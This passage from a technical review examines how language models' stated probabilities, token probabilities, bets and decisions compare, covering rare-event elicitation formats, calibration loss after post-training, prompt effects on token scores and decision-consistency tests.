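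| Logarithmic scale | 3 | The model misreads an unfamiliar scale |
| Reference events | Between two known risks | The answer depends on which events the prompt lists |

Some forecasting studies already let models give very small and very large probabilities. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for decimals from 0 to 1. But a model that is allowed to write 0.001 may still not do so, because models tend strongly toward round numbers when they have nothing to calculate.

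Rounding on a logarithmic scale can cause the same relative error in a probability however rare the event is. *The Improbability Scale* proposes $-\log_{10} p$, on which having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, being struck by lightning within a given year 5.4 and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. Rounding a score to one decimal place changes the probability by at most 12%. Probabilities near certainty all score close to zero (99.9% scores 0.0004), so a researcher has to ask about the complement or use log-odds, which spread out both ends.

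The format also affects averaging. If two runs give "1 in 100" and "1 in 10,000", averaging the denominators gives 1 in 5,050, while averaging the probabilities gives 1 in 198. Averaging the logarithms gives 1 in 1,000.

The question format can greatly change people's probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

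The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. People may have chosen X to fit among the examples, or percentages may have drawn the first answers toward the familiar range of 1 to 99. In either case, most respondents can't have started with a firm estimate. Specialists might be less affected, but the survey didn't test them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan for further work on the forecasting tournament behind the survey, includes better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research topics.

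In an experiment with 3,207 people, LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) found that the "1 in X" format did not uniformly raise perceived risk, contrary to earlier results. Reading a probability is a different task from producing one, so this finding may not apply to elicitation. For experts who have to produce many probabilities, *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a vertical scale marked with both numbers and words, which gives them fixed points for comparison.

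There is little evidence on language models. Jhang preregistered a comparison of frequency and probability formats, but the outcome measure is a slope across a set of problems, which provides little information about answers below 1%. The missing experiment would vary the format and the examples independently. Half the prompts would ask for a percentage with decimals and half for "1 in N", and within each half, some would list common events, some rare events and some none. If answers follow the examples in both formats, anchoring is the cause. If percentages give higher answers than "1 in N" with the same examples, the format has an effect of its own.

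A researcher can also avoid tiny numbers by breaking the event into stages. Parulekar and Liu's method for rare outputs does this by multiplying a series of larger conditional probabilities. Three stages with a 10% chance each give 0.1%, and no single answer is near the floor. But the errors at each stage also multiply.

### Events with a known small chance

When the true probability is known, we can measure a model's error from a single answer instead of thousands of outcomes. For example, the chance that all dice show six is 0.46% for three dice, 0.077% for four and 0.013% for five. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) uses 1,728 questions about dice events and their complements to check the open model Gemma-2-9b for coherence and accuracy.

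The question has to ask for the probability, because asking a model to simulate a roll doesn't test its probability estimate. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), for example, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat put nearly all their token probability on "heads" when asked to flip a coin.

Dice problems are best suited to testing how a model reports its estimates. If a model can calculate 1/1,296 but writes 1%, its estimate is right and the problem is the format. Dice are a poor test of judgment about real risks because the answers are so easy to calculate. Published base rates, such as deaths from lightning, are a better test of that judgment, but a model may answer wrongly because it recalls the wrong figure. A model may also not distinguish finely between rare events, and changing the number scale can't fix that. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that the probabilities language models assign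 to text don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

Simulations let us measure the chance of an uncertain event. Lee and colleagues propose running a game many times from the same starting point, with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event happens. Measuring a 0.1% chance with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 runs, which is a lot of computing, but the runs are independent by design.

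### An upper-tail error that grows with capability

A study of the same simulated games found an error near one end of the distribution that gets worse in more capable models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked for five points of a distribution instead of one probability. For a civilization's future treasury, the model gave values that it expected the outcome to stay below with a chance of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% (p10 to p90). The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold $z$:

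$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value up to $z$, and $y$ is the outcome. Merrill and colleagues correlated accuracy with an index of general capability across 28 models. More capable models did better on forecasts 30 turns ahead, where the correlation was +.67. At 210 turns it was −.42, with a 95% interval from −.72 to −.02. The change came mainly from p90, where the correlation fell from +.78 to −.57 on quantities that often decline, while p10 showed little trend.

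The trigger was accelerating growth that later broke off. The correlation was −.62 on synthetic epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, and +.61 on series with linear growth and a similar crash. On measles data from US states between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers did not select for severe outbreaks, the correlation was +.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

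A simple format effect can't explain this pattern, because rounding, a floor or a pull toward 50% should affect both ends of the distribution, whether the series is linear or exponential. The failure also appeared without quantiles. Merrill and colleagues had four versions of Llama 3.1 continue a list of numbers, and compared the base models with those trained to follow instructions. At the longest horizon, instruction training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model, but never did so with linear growth.

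The models' written reasoning also suggests a problem with the estimates themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −.49 to +.39, which a fault in the number format alone would not explain. The same kind of label made no difference for hyperinflation.

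The scoring step, however, accounts for part of the one-sidedness. Case counts can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose a forecast has a median of 1,000 and a range from 500 to 2,000, and a second forecast widens it to between 10 and 100,000, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The penalty on p90 is

$$0.9\,(y-p_{90}) \text{ if } y > p_{90}, \qquad 0.1\,(p_{90}-y) \text{ otherwise}$$

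and p10 has the same formula with the weights exchanged. If the outcome is 300, the penalty on p90 rises from 170 to 9,970, while the penalty on p10 falls from 180 to 29. An equal loss of precision in both directions would look like an error in the upper tail alone.

The more capable models had *better* upper tails by another measure, how often outcomes fell below p90. This should happen in 90% of cases. Averaged over models, it happened in only 61% of cases in the game and 21% for measles, but more capable models came closer to 90% in both. Their worse CRPS must therefore come from the size of their overshoots. Some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 on the measles data, compared with roughly 400 for three Mistral models. A decoding fault could produce such an average by generating a few absurdly large numbers, but it could not easily produce the widespread failures in the Llama experiment.

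The models also rank differently when the same forecasts are scored at a single threshold. When Merrill and colleagues used the forecasts to calculate the chance of exceeding the median outcome, capability had a correlation of +.50 with Brier score, compared with −.51 with CRPS. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions could miss the overshoots entirely.

Other numerical forecasts show no such decline. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 news-based questions, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. The main score is logarithmic, so it measures errors by their ratio. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured only 79.1% of outcomes, so values it treated as unlikely occurred about twice as often as they should have. A 1% floor instead overstates small chances. The direction of a tail error can therefore depend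 on whether the question fixes the event and asks for a probability, or fixes the probability and asks for a value.

A direct test would compare a model's answers to quantile and probability questions. If a model gives 100,000 as its p90, a researcher can ask in a separate conversation, with the same data, for the chance that the value exceeds 100,000. An answer near 10% would mean that the high p90 reflects the model's estimate, while an answer of 1% would suggest that asking for quantiles inflated the p90.

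## Why token probabilities are not an artifact-free benchmark

A token probability is the chance that the model writes a particular string, so it depends on wording, length and format as well as on what the model takes to be true. Token probabilities come straight from the model's logits and can take any value between 0 and 1, which avoids the errors that arise when the model has to choose a number, round it or write it out. But they still aren't a pure measure of the model's confidence, so a difference between a token probability and a stated number may not come from an error in the stated number.

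### The probability of a string

The sequence likelihood of an answer with $n$ tokens is the product $L$ of its token probabilities, and the length-normalized form is their geometric mean, $\bar L = L^{1/n}$.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France in one of three ways, or else gets it wrong:

| Answer | Tokens | $L$ | $\bar L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | .50 | .50 |
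| "It's Paris" | 3 | .30 | .67 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 6 | .15 | .73 |

The model's answer is Paris 95% of the time, but no score in the table is close to .95. Length normalization reverses the order, so the least likely phrasing gets the highest score. It also raises the scores of names whose later tokens are predictable. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of .2 and the rest are nearly certain, the name scores .67.

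Adding up the phrasings solves the problem of wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning $k$ as

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $B$ assigns every possible text $z$ to a meaning. Nobody can list all the texts, so they sample 50 answers per question, group them by meaning and count. This brings back sampling error. An answer with a true probability of 1% is missing from a set of 50 samples about 60% of the time, so the method is of little use for tail probabilities.

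P(True) avoids both the sum and the sampling. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer $a$, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and use the probability of the label:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A} \mid x, a)}{p(\text{A} \mid x, a) + p(\text{B} \mid x, a)}$$

The length of the answer no longer enters the calculation, though its wording is still in the prompt and can influence the result.

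Continuous scores can bunch together, as written numbers do. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had a token confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Confidence can't rank those questions against each other, and each wrong answer among them receives an infinite log penalty.

### Calibration before and after post-training

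Early results made token probabilities look trustworthy. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic mostly studied base models, which have only learned to predict text. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single token. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on these questions. It was also well calibrated on true-or-false versions, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. The models were evidently better at comparing the listed options than at judging whether any of them was right.

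P(True) for the models' own answers was less reliable. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Since P(True) already tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without examples, much of the compression toward 50% was probably an elicitation artifact.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the same model before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. On part of MMLU, the pre-trained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Post-training made calibration significantly worse.

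This is what the two training objectives would lead one to expect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence makes one of them right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer with probability $p$, the expected log score (used in pre-training) and the expected reward (one point per right answer) are

$$0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

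The log score is highest at $p = 0.7$, while the reward is highest at $p = 1$. Post-training usually also penalizes large departures from the original model, which limits the push toward $p = 1$ but doesn't remove it. A token probability of 99% may therefore mean only that training concentrated probability on that answer, not that the answer has a 99% chance of being right.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in more than 650 evaluations. They argue that a base model with miscalibrated answers could easily improve its log score, so pre-training should remove the error if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

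Three versions of Mistral-7B help separate the effects of different types of training. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with the log score. Both were better calibrated than a third version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the preferred answer in each pair.

Base models also became miscalibrated on math problems when they reasoned before answering. On an easy set of problems, the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples, so treating its share of the samples as confidence made the models look underconfident.

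Part of the damage that post-training does to calibration is only a change of scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on three sets of questions. With two options, this temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5, so the original calibration slope was roughly 0.4. Temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so greedy decoding would give the same answers with or without it.

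Later studies differ on how much calibration error a single change of scale can remove. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that temperature scaling with labeled answers removed most of it, reducing the average ECE of post-trained models from .218 to .041. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling removed less than half of a DPO-trained model's error, reducing its ECE from .195 to .113, while fine-tuning for calibration reduced it to .024.

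These distortions matter for the model that reports 5% for 1% events. Suppose its token probability for such an event is 1%. The model's estimate may be 1%, which it inflates when it writes, or post-training may have pushed the token probability down. If post-training multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, undoing this turns 1% into 14%. The token probability alone therefore can't show whether the stated 5% is too high or too low.

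### The same answer after different prompts

The prompt affects token probabilities too. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, the mean token probability of the same answers rose from .149 after a bare question to .732 after the prompt that had produced them. The experiment also shows what this does to comparisons with stated confidence. Five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, which makes 20 combinations of model and dataset. One prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each guess, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong, and computed the guess's length-normalized token probability in three contexts:

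| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question and "Answer:" | .309 | .568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | .297 | .549 |
| Token probability after the original prompt and "Guess:" | .308 | .757 |
| Stated probability | .433 | .702 |

The average ECE of the token scores barely changed between the bare question and the original prompt, but only because ECE ignores the direction of the error. The mean token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

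For each combination, Kim and Kang calculated the gap between the ECE of the stated probabilities and that of the token scores. After the bare question, the gap averaged .304 in size. Switching to the original prompt changed the gap by an average of .287, almost as much as its original size, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it reversed which measure was better calibrated. The AUROC gap averaged .145 and changed by .189, again with 8 clear reversals.

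The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, which rules out a simple rescaling of the scores. A single increasing function would have left the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The prompt therefore changed which answers were scored as more likely than others.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time:

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
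|---|---|---|
| Question, reply opening with "Answer:" | .185 | .549 |
| Question, reply opening with "Guess:" | .229 | .611 |
| Plus an instruction to give only a short guess | .582 | .719 |
| Plus the rest of the output template | .663 | .759 |
| Plus the request for a probability | .732 | .757 |

Instructing the model to give a short guess had the largest effect. Asking for a probability raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking. These effects depend somewhat on the order of the edits. For example, when "Answer:" was in place throughout, asking for a probability lowered AUROC by .033.

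A likely explanation is that the score includes the chance of answering in a short format at all:

$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{short format}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{short format})$$

Suppose that when a model answers in one word, it gives a right answer to one question with probability .9 and a wrong answer to another with probability .5. If the prompt contains only the question, the model may start a full sentence instead. If it answers in one word 10% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, the token probabilities of these answers are .1 × .9 = .09 and .4 × .5 = .20, so the wrong answer ranks higher. An instruction to give only a short guess makes the probability of a one-word answer close to 1 for both questions, which restores the order.

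The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the simpler prompt asked for a single letter on those questions, and the AUROC gap moved by only .043 on average. The ECE gap also moved little for all five models except Qwen3.5-9B. In base models, which have no chat training, the shift was about half as large for ECE and had no consistent direction for AUROC. Model size doesn't seem to explain this difference, since the shift was at least as large in post-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters.

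The size of the main result therefore depends on the starting prompt. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, switching to the original prompt moved the ECE gap by .113 and the AUROC gap by .050, with no clear reversals. Much of the .287 comes from scoring a short answer where the model would often have written something else.

Token scores also favor answers that the model generated under the same prompt. Each model answered the questions again under the short-guess instruction. When the original and new answers were scored after the bare question, their mean scores were nearly the same. When they were scored after the original prompt, the mean was .187 higher for the answers generated under that prompt. Greedy decoding picks tokens because they are probable in that context, which may be one reason the scores after the original prompt were always too high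 on average.

Recalibration doesn't transfer between contexts either. Isotonic regression fitted in the same context gave the token scores a Brier score of .196 after the bare question and .170 after the original prompt. Applying either curve to the other context raised the Brier score to about .32, worse than reporting 50% for every answer.

Studies of whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated are hard to interpret because they compute the token score after different prompts. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods in total. Some methods computed the token score after a prompt that asked for confidence and others after one that didn't, and four of the fifteen descriptions didn't fully specify the context.

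### Right answers and right proportions

In these experiments, every question has a right answer, and a good token probability matches the chance that the model's answer is right. If someone asks a model to flip a coin, "heads" is always a valid reply, but the proportion of heads over many flips can be wrong.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether models' probabilities match the odds implied by a text. In one text, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and grabs one, and the model has to fill in its color. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, but the contents of the bag imply 50.3%. Other texts described, for example, lightning striking one of two kinds of tree, or a number drawn uniformly from an interval.

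For the marbles, the error measure is equivalent to $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in the probability of one color when the two colors' probabilities add up to 1. Converted back into percentage points, some of the average errors are:

| Model or rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always give 70% to the more numerous color | 11 points |
| Choose probabilities at random | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5, the best of 12 post-trained models | 21 points |
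| GPT-4o | 28 points |
| Always give 100% to the more numerous color | 33 points |

Irrelevant details had large effects. When the text mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o mini gave nearly all the probability to purple, regardless of how many marbles there were of each color, but when white came first, it favored the color with more marbles.

Base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colors and the rest on other continuations. Post-training raised this share in every open model tested but concentrated it too heavily on one color.

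An update, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), ran 10,000 new examples per model and found different but stable biases in newer models. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the color mentioned first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, so their results don't describe how they behave when reasoning.

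*Certain but not Probable?* distinguishes between giving valid answers and giving them in the correct proportions. Its ten tasks included rolling a die, drawing a card and spinning a roulette wheel, and every reply from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat was a possible outcome. But GPT-4.1 rolled a four every time, with an average token probability of .96, or .92 when the prompt called the die fair. Asking for a random choice could make the proportions worse. DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for the card it named rose from about .6 to .994 when the prompt asked it to pick a card uniformly at random, and it named the seven of hearts every time. In the conversations shown in the paper, both models described the correct odds in words.

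GPT-5.2's habit of always choosing the more numerous color is the best strategy for guessing a single marble, but it is wrong for simulating many draws. A simulation of a thousand draws from the bag should produce about 503 red marbles, and GPT-5.2's habit would produce a thousand. Lovering and colleagues assume that token probabilities should match the proportions in the text. A mismatch is a fault in a simulator, but it doesn't prove that the model misjudges the odds.

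Forecasts can have the same ambiguity. A token probability of 99% for "yes" on an election question may mean that the model considers the event nearly certain, or only that "yes" is the best one-word answer, as with GPT-5's repeated yes-or-no answers in Prophet Arena.

### When stated and token confidence disagree

If the two scores disagree, they can't both be the probability of the same event, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. With dice and cards, the models described the odds correctly, but their token probabilities were far off. On Kim and Kang's questions after the original prompt, the token scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated numbers did.

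Stated confidence can depend on wording too. Kim and Kang supplied models with an answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. On TriviaQA, models gave the dataset's standard form of an answer .114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed, although both were correct. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only .056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. An answer's wording could therefore affect stated confidence more than its correctness.

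Agreement between the two scores doesn't prove they are accurate. Post-training can push both in the same direction, and a model that has written out its reasoning may just repeat the conclusion. Once the text says that the answer must be Paris, "Paris" will have a high token probability even if the reasoning was bad.

A fair comparison would use the same answer, evidence and reasoning for both scores, and both would refer to the same event. P(True) suits this better than the likelihood of the answer because it concerns whether the answer is right. The researcher can swap the labels for "true" and "false" and average the results, then repeat the test with several prompts that ask for the same format. If the two scores differ by no more than the results vary between those prompts, the difference is little evidence about the model's estimate.

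A disagreement that survives these checks may contain useful information. To find out, a researcher can fit

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(c_{\text{stated}}) + \beta_2 \operatorname{logit}(c_{\text{token}})$$

on some questions and test it on others, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward. If the token score improves the predictions, the model's output distribution contains information about correctness that the stated number leaves out. That would be evidence of a loss somewhere between the model's computation and its report. It would not make the token score the model's belief, because a score can help to predict right answers and still have the wrong scale.

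## Whether decisions and bets agree with the stated probability

A choice between actions gives a second measurement of a model's estimate, because the better action depends on how likely the event is. Suppose a model states a probability of 5%. In a separate conversation, a researcher offers it a bet that wins 49 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. A bet that wins $r$ points for each point at risk breaks even at a probability of

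$$\tau = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

which is 2% here. At 5%, the bet gains 0.05 × 49 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.5 points on average, so a model that refuses it contradicts its own statement. At 1%, the bet loses half a point on average. The refusal would therefore make sense if the model's estimate were 1% and an elicitation artifact had turned it into 5%.

Preferences can also explain the refusal. A model that weighs losses three times as heavily as gains would turn the bet down even if its estimate were 5%. A single choice can't separate the two explanations, just as win odds alone couldn't separate bettors' love of risk from mistaken beliefs. The researcher can learn more by also offering the opposite bet, which wins 1 point if the event doesn't happen and loses 49 if it does. A model that accepts this bet probably has an estimate below 2%, while one that refuses both may be averse to betting.

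### Tests that leave the preferences open

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made the model's choices. The test doesn't assume what the model's preferences are, so this decision-maker can value the outcomes in any way. The decision-maker can also choose with some randomness, but has to meet two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

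*Sufficiency* means that once we know the stated probability, knowing the action doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose a model states 10% for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in twenty of them. If six of those twenty (30%) and four of the other eighty (5%) are ill, then ten of the hundred are ill and the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But the diagnosed patients are ill more often than the others, so the diagnoses must reflect information that the stated probabilities don't.

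*Monotonicity* means that as the stated probability rises, choices shift toward actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. For stated probabilities $p < p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

where $q_a(p)$ is how often the model takes action $a$ when it states $p$, and $d_a$ is how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Yamin and colleagues don't set the values $d_a$ themselves. They sort the stated probabilities into five groups and look for any values that make the sum rise from each group to the next.

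They ran both tests on four medical tasks. Two used patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a pediatric expert had built for fever and crying in children. The language models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. For each of 200 cases per task, repeated five times, each language model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

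All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted the outcomes from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together:

| Model | Average cut in squared error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
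| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The action cut the error most for heart disease, by 16% on average, and least for fever, by 2%. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, so some of the failures were too small to matter for prediction.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities with isotonic regression did not restore sufficiency. In the example with a hundred patients, recalibration would give everyone reported at 10% the same new number, so the twenty and the eighty would still be indistinguishable. Risk aversion can't explain the failures either, since a cautious decision-maker with the same belief about two patients would have no reason to treat the sicker one differently.

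A model's decisions sometimes contain information that its stated probability leaves out, which is called a failure of sufficiency. Rounding can explain such failures. If a model writes 10% for estimates of both 6% and 14% but acts on the estimates, its actions will reflect the difference. Random variation is another possible cause. The model reasons afresh in each conversation, so a decision and a probability from separate conversations are two noisy readings, which together contain more information than one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then state a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A failure of sufficiency therefore shows that the stated number is an incomplete summary,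 but not that the model is withholding information.

The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed, six were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way, and one, Llama on the fever task, clearly failed. Llama passed by the widest margin on the crying task, even though its actions there also carried the most information beyond the stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues also ran a coherence test similar to Potash's. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

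Passing both tests would show only that some decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have acted the same way. A model that misreports consistently can therefore pass both, and a model that writes random numbers and acts at random satisfies sufficiency.

The tests also fail to detect compression. If a model divides the log-odds of every estimate by 1.56 before reporting it, the reports stay in the same order and separate the same cases, so sufficiency and monotonicity hold as before. The tests can detect lost information but not a distorted scale. To check the scale, a researcher needs choices with known payoffs and has to assume that the model acts on those payoffs.

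### Decisions with stated costs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases from which the right probability for a new case could be worked out. Each model stated that probability and, in separate conversations, made nine decisions whose costs put the break-even point at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The researchers then split the model's total regret, the expected cost of its choices above the minimum, into two parts:

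$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{residual}}$$

Belief loss is the regret that would follow from acting on the stated probability. The residual is the actual regret minus the belief loss. For example, if an event has a 1% chance and the model states 5%, the model may be offered a bet that breaks even at 2%. Acting on the 5% would mean taking the bet, which loses half a point on average. If the model refuses the bet, its actual regret is zero and its residual is minus half a point. A negative residual therefore means that the model chose better than it would have by acting on its stated probability.

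These are some of the results for tables with five features per case, as fractions of the largest possible loss:

| Model | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | .021 | .017 | .005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | .034 | .015 | .019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | .016 | .026 | −.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | .093 | .031 | .061 |

Gemini's negative residual suggests that its decisions were based on better estimates than it stated, which would make part of its belief loss an elicitation artifact. For GPT-5.5, turning reasoning off barely changed the accuracy of its stated probabilities but made its decisions worse.

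Some contradictions between a stated probability and a choice are mistakes in working out the choice, which is a simpler explanation for that second result than a hidden belief. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision, it reliably chose the better action with reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without it.

Belief loss also depends on which probability is treated as correct. The true probability in these tables depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt didn't say so. When Sun and colleagues instead used the frequency among past cases with exactly the same features, average regret fell by 25%. Part of the apparent error therefore came from a different but reasonable reading of the table.

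### Bets against the stated belief

Researchers can compare a model's bets on real events with its stated probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from Metaculus. Each model had an imaginary $100 and saw a market probability that set the payoffs. To be consistent with its stated probability, a model should bet on "yes" when that probability is above the market's and on "no" when it is below.

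No model's bets matched its belief more than 79% of the time, whether the researchers took the belief from a written number or from token probabilities. The GPT models often bet against their beliefs more than half the time.

Pal and colleagues ruled out the most obvious explanation by having the models bet on a coin toss. When the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%, six of the seven models bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. The models' bets mostly went the same way whether the prompt told them to maximize expected money or its logarithm, so they weren't picking sides at random either.

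However, the model had different evidence when it bet than when it stated its belief. In the sample prompts, only the betting prompt gives a market probability, and it tells the model to form its own estimate first. A model shown "0.454" may reasonably revise its estimate toward that figure. When the belief and the market probability are close, a small random change in the estimate can also reverse the direction of the bet.

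Random changes alone can't make a model bet against its stated probability more than half the time, so a higher rate must have a systematic cause. One possible cause is the sample prompt, which includes a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no". Another is compression, where the model states probabilities closer to 50% than its actual estimates. If a model's estimate is 10%, its stated probability is 20% and the market is at 15%, a bet on "no" fits the estimate but contradicts the stated probability.

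Pal and colleagues also report that better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently with their token probabilities, with rank correlations of −.46 and −.25 for the two goals. With only seven models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### What the size of a stake measures

The amount a model bets might show how sure it is, but this depends on its goal. A bettor who maximizes expected money should stake everything on a favorable bet and nothing on an unfavorable one, so the amount adds no information. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that a standard payout rule for groups of forecasters has the same all-or-nothing effect. Their remedy is a charge that grows with the square of the stake $w$. If a forecaster expects an advantage of $A$ per point staked, the expected payoff and the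 best stake are

$$wA - c\,w^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = \frac{A}{2c}$$

so the stake becomes proportional to the advantage. Maximizing the logarithm of wealth also produces graded stakes. With a market probability of $m$ and a belief of $p$ above it, the best fraction of capital to bet on "yes" is $(p-m)/(1-m)$, known as the Kelly stake.

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested stakes in an invented currency. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 math and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted. In the other they started with a million "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could be chance ($p=.089$). The stakes did separate good predictions from bad ones:

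| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern may come from changes over time. The models learned the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their average capital also grew, from 1 million to 4.3 million coins, so they could place larger bets as their predictions improved. But the change in accuracy across rounds is too small to explain the whole difference between 74% and 99%.

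The stakes also can't be read as probabilities. Predictions backed by only a few coins were right about three times in four, although such small bets at even odds would suggest a belief near 50%. One model bet a single coin on every prediction in the first round of one run, which looks more like general caution than 150 separate judgments. Todasco didn't collect stated probabilities, so the study can't show whether the stakes agreed with them.

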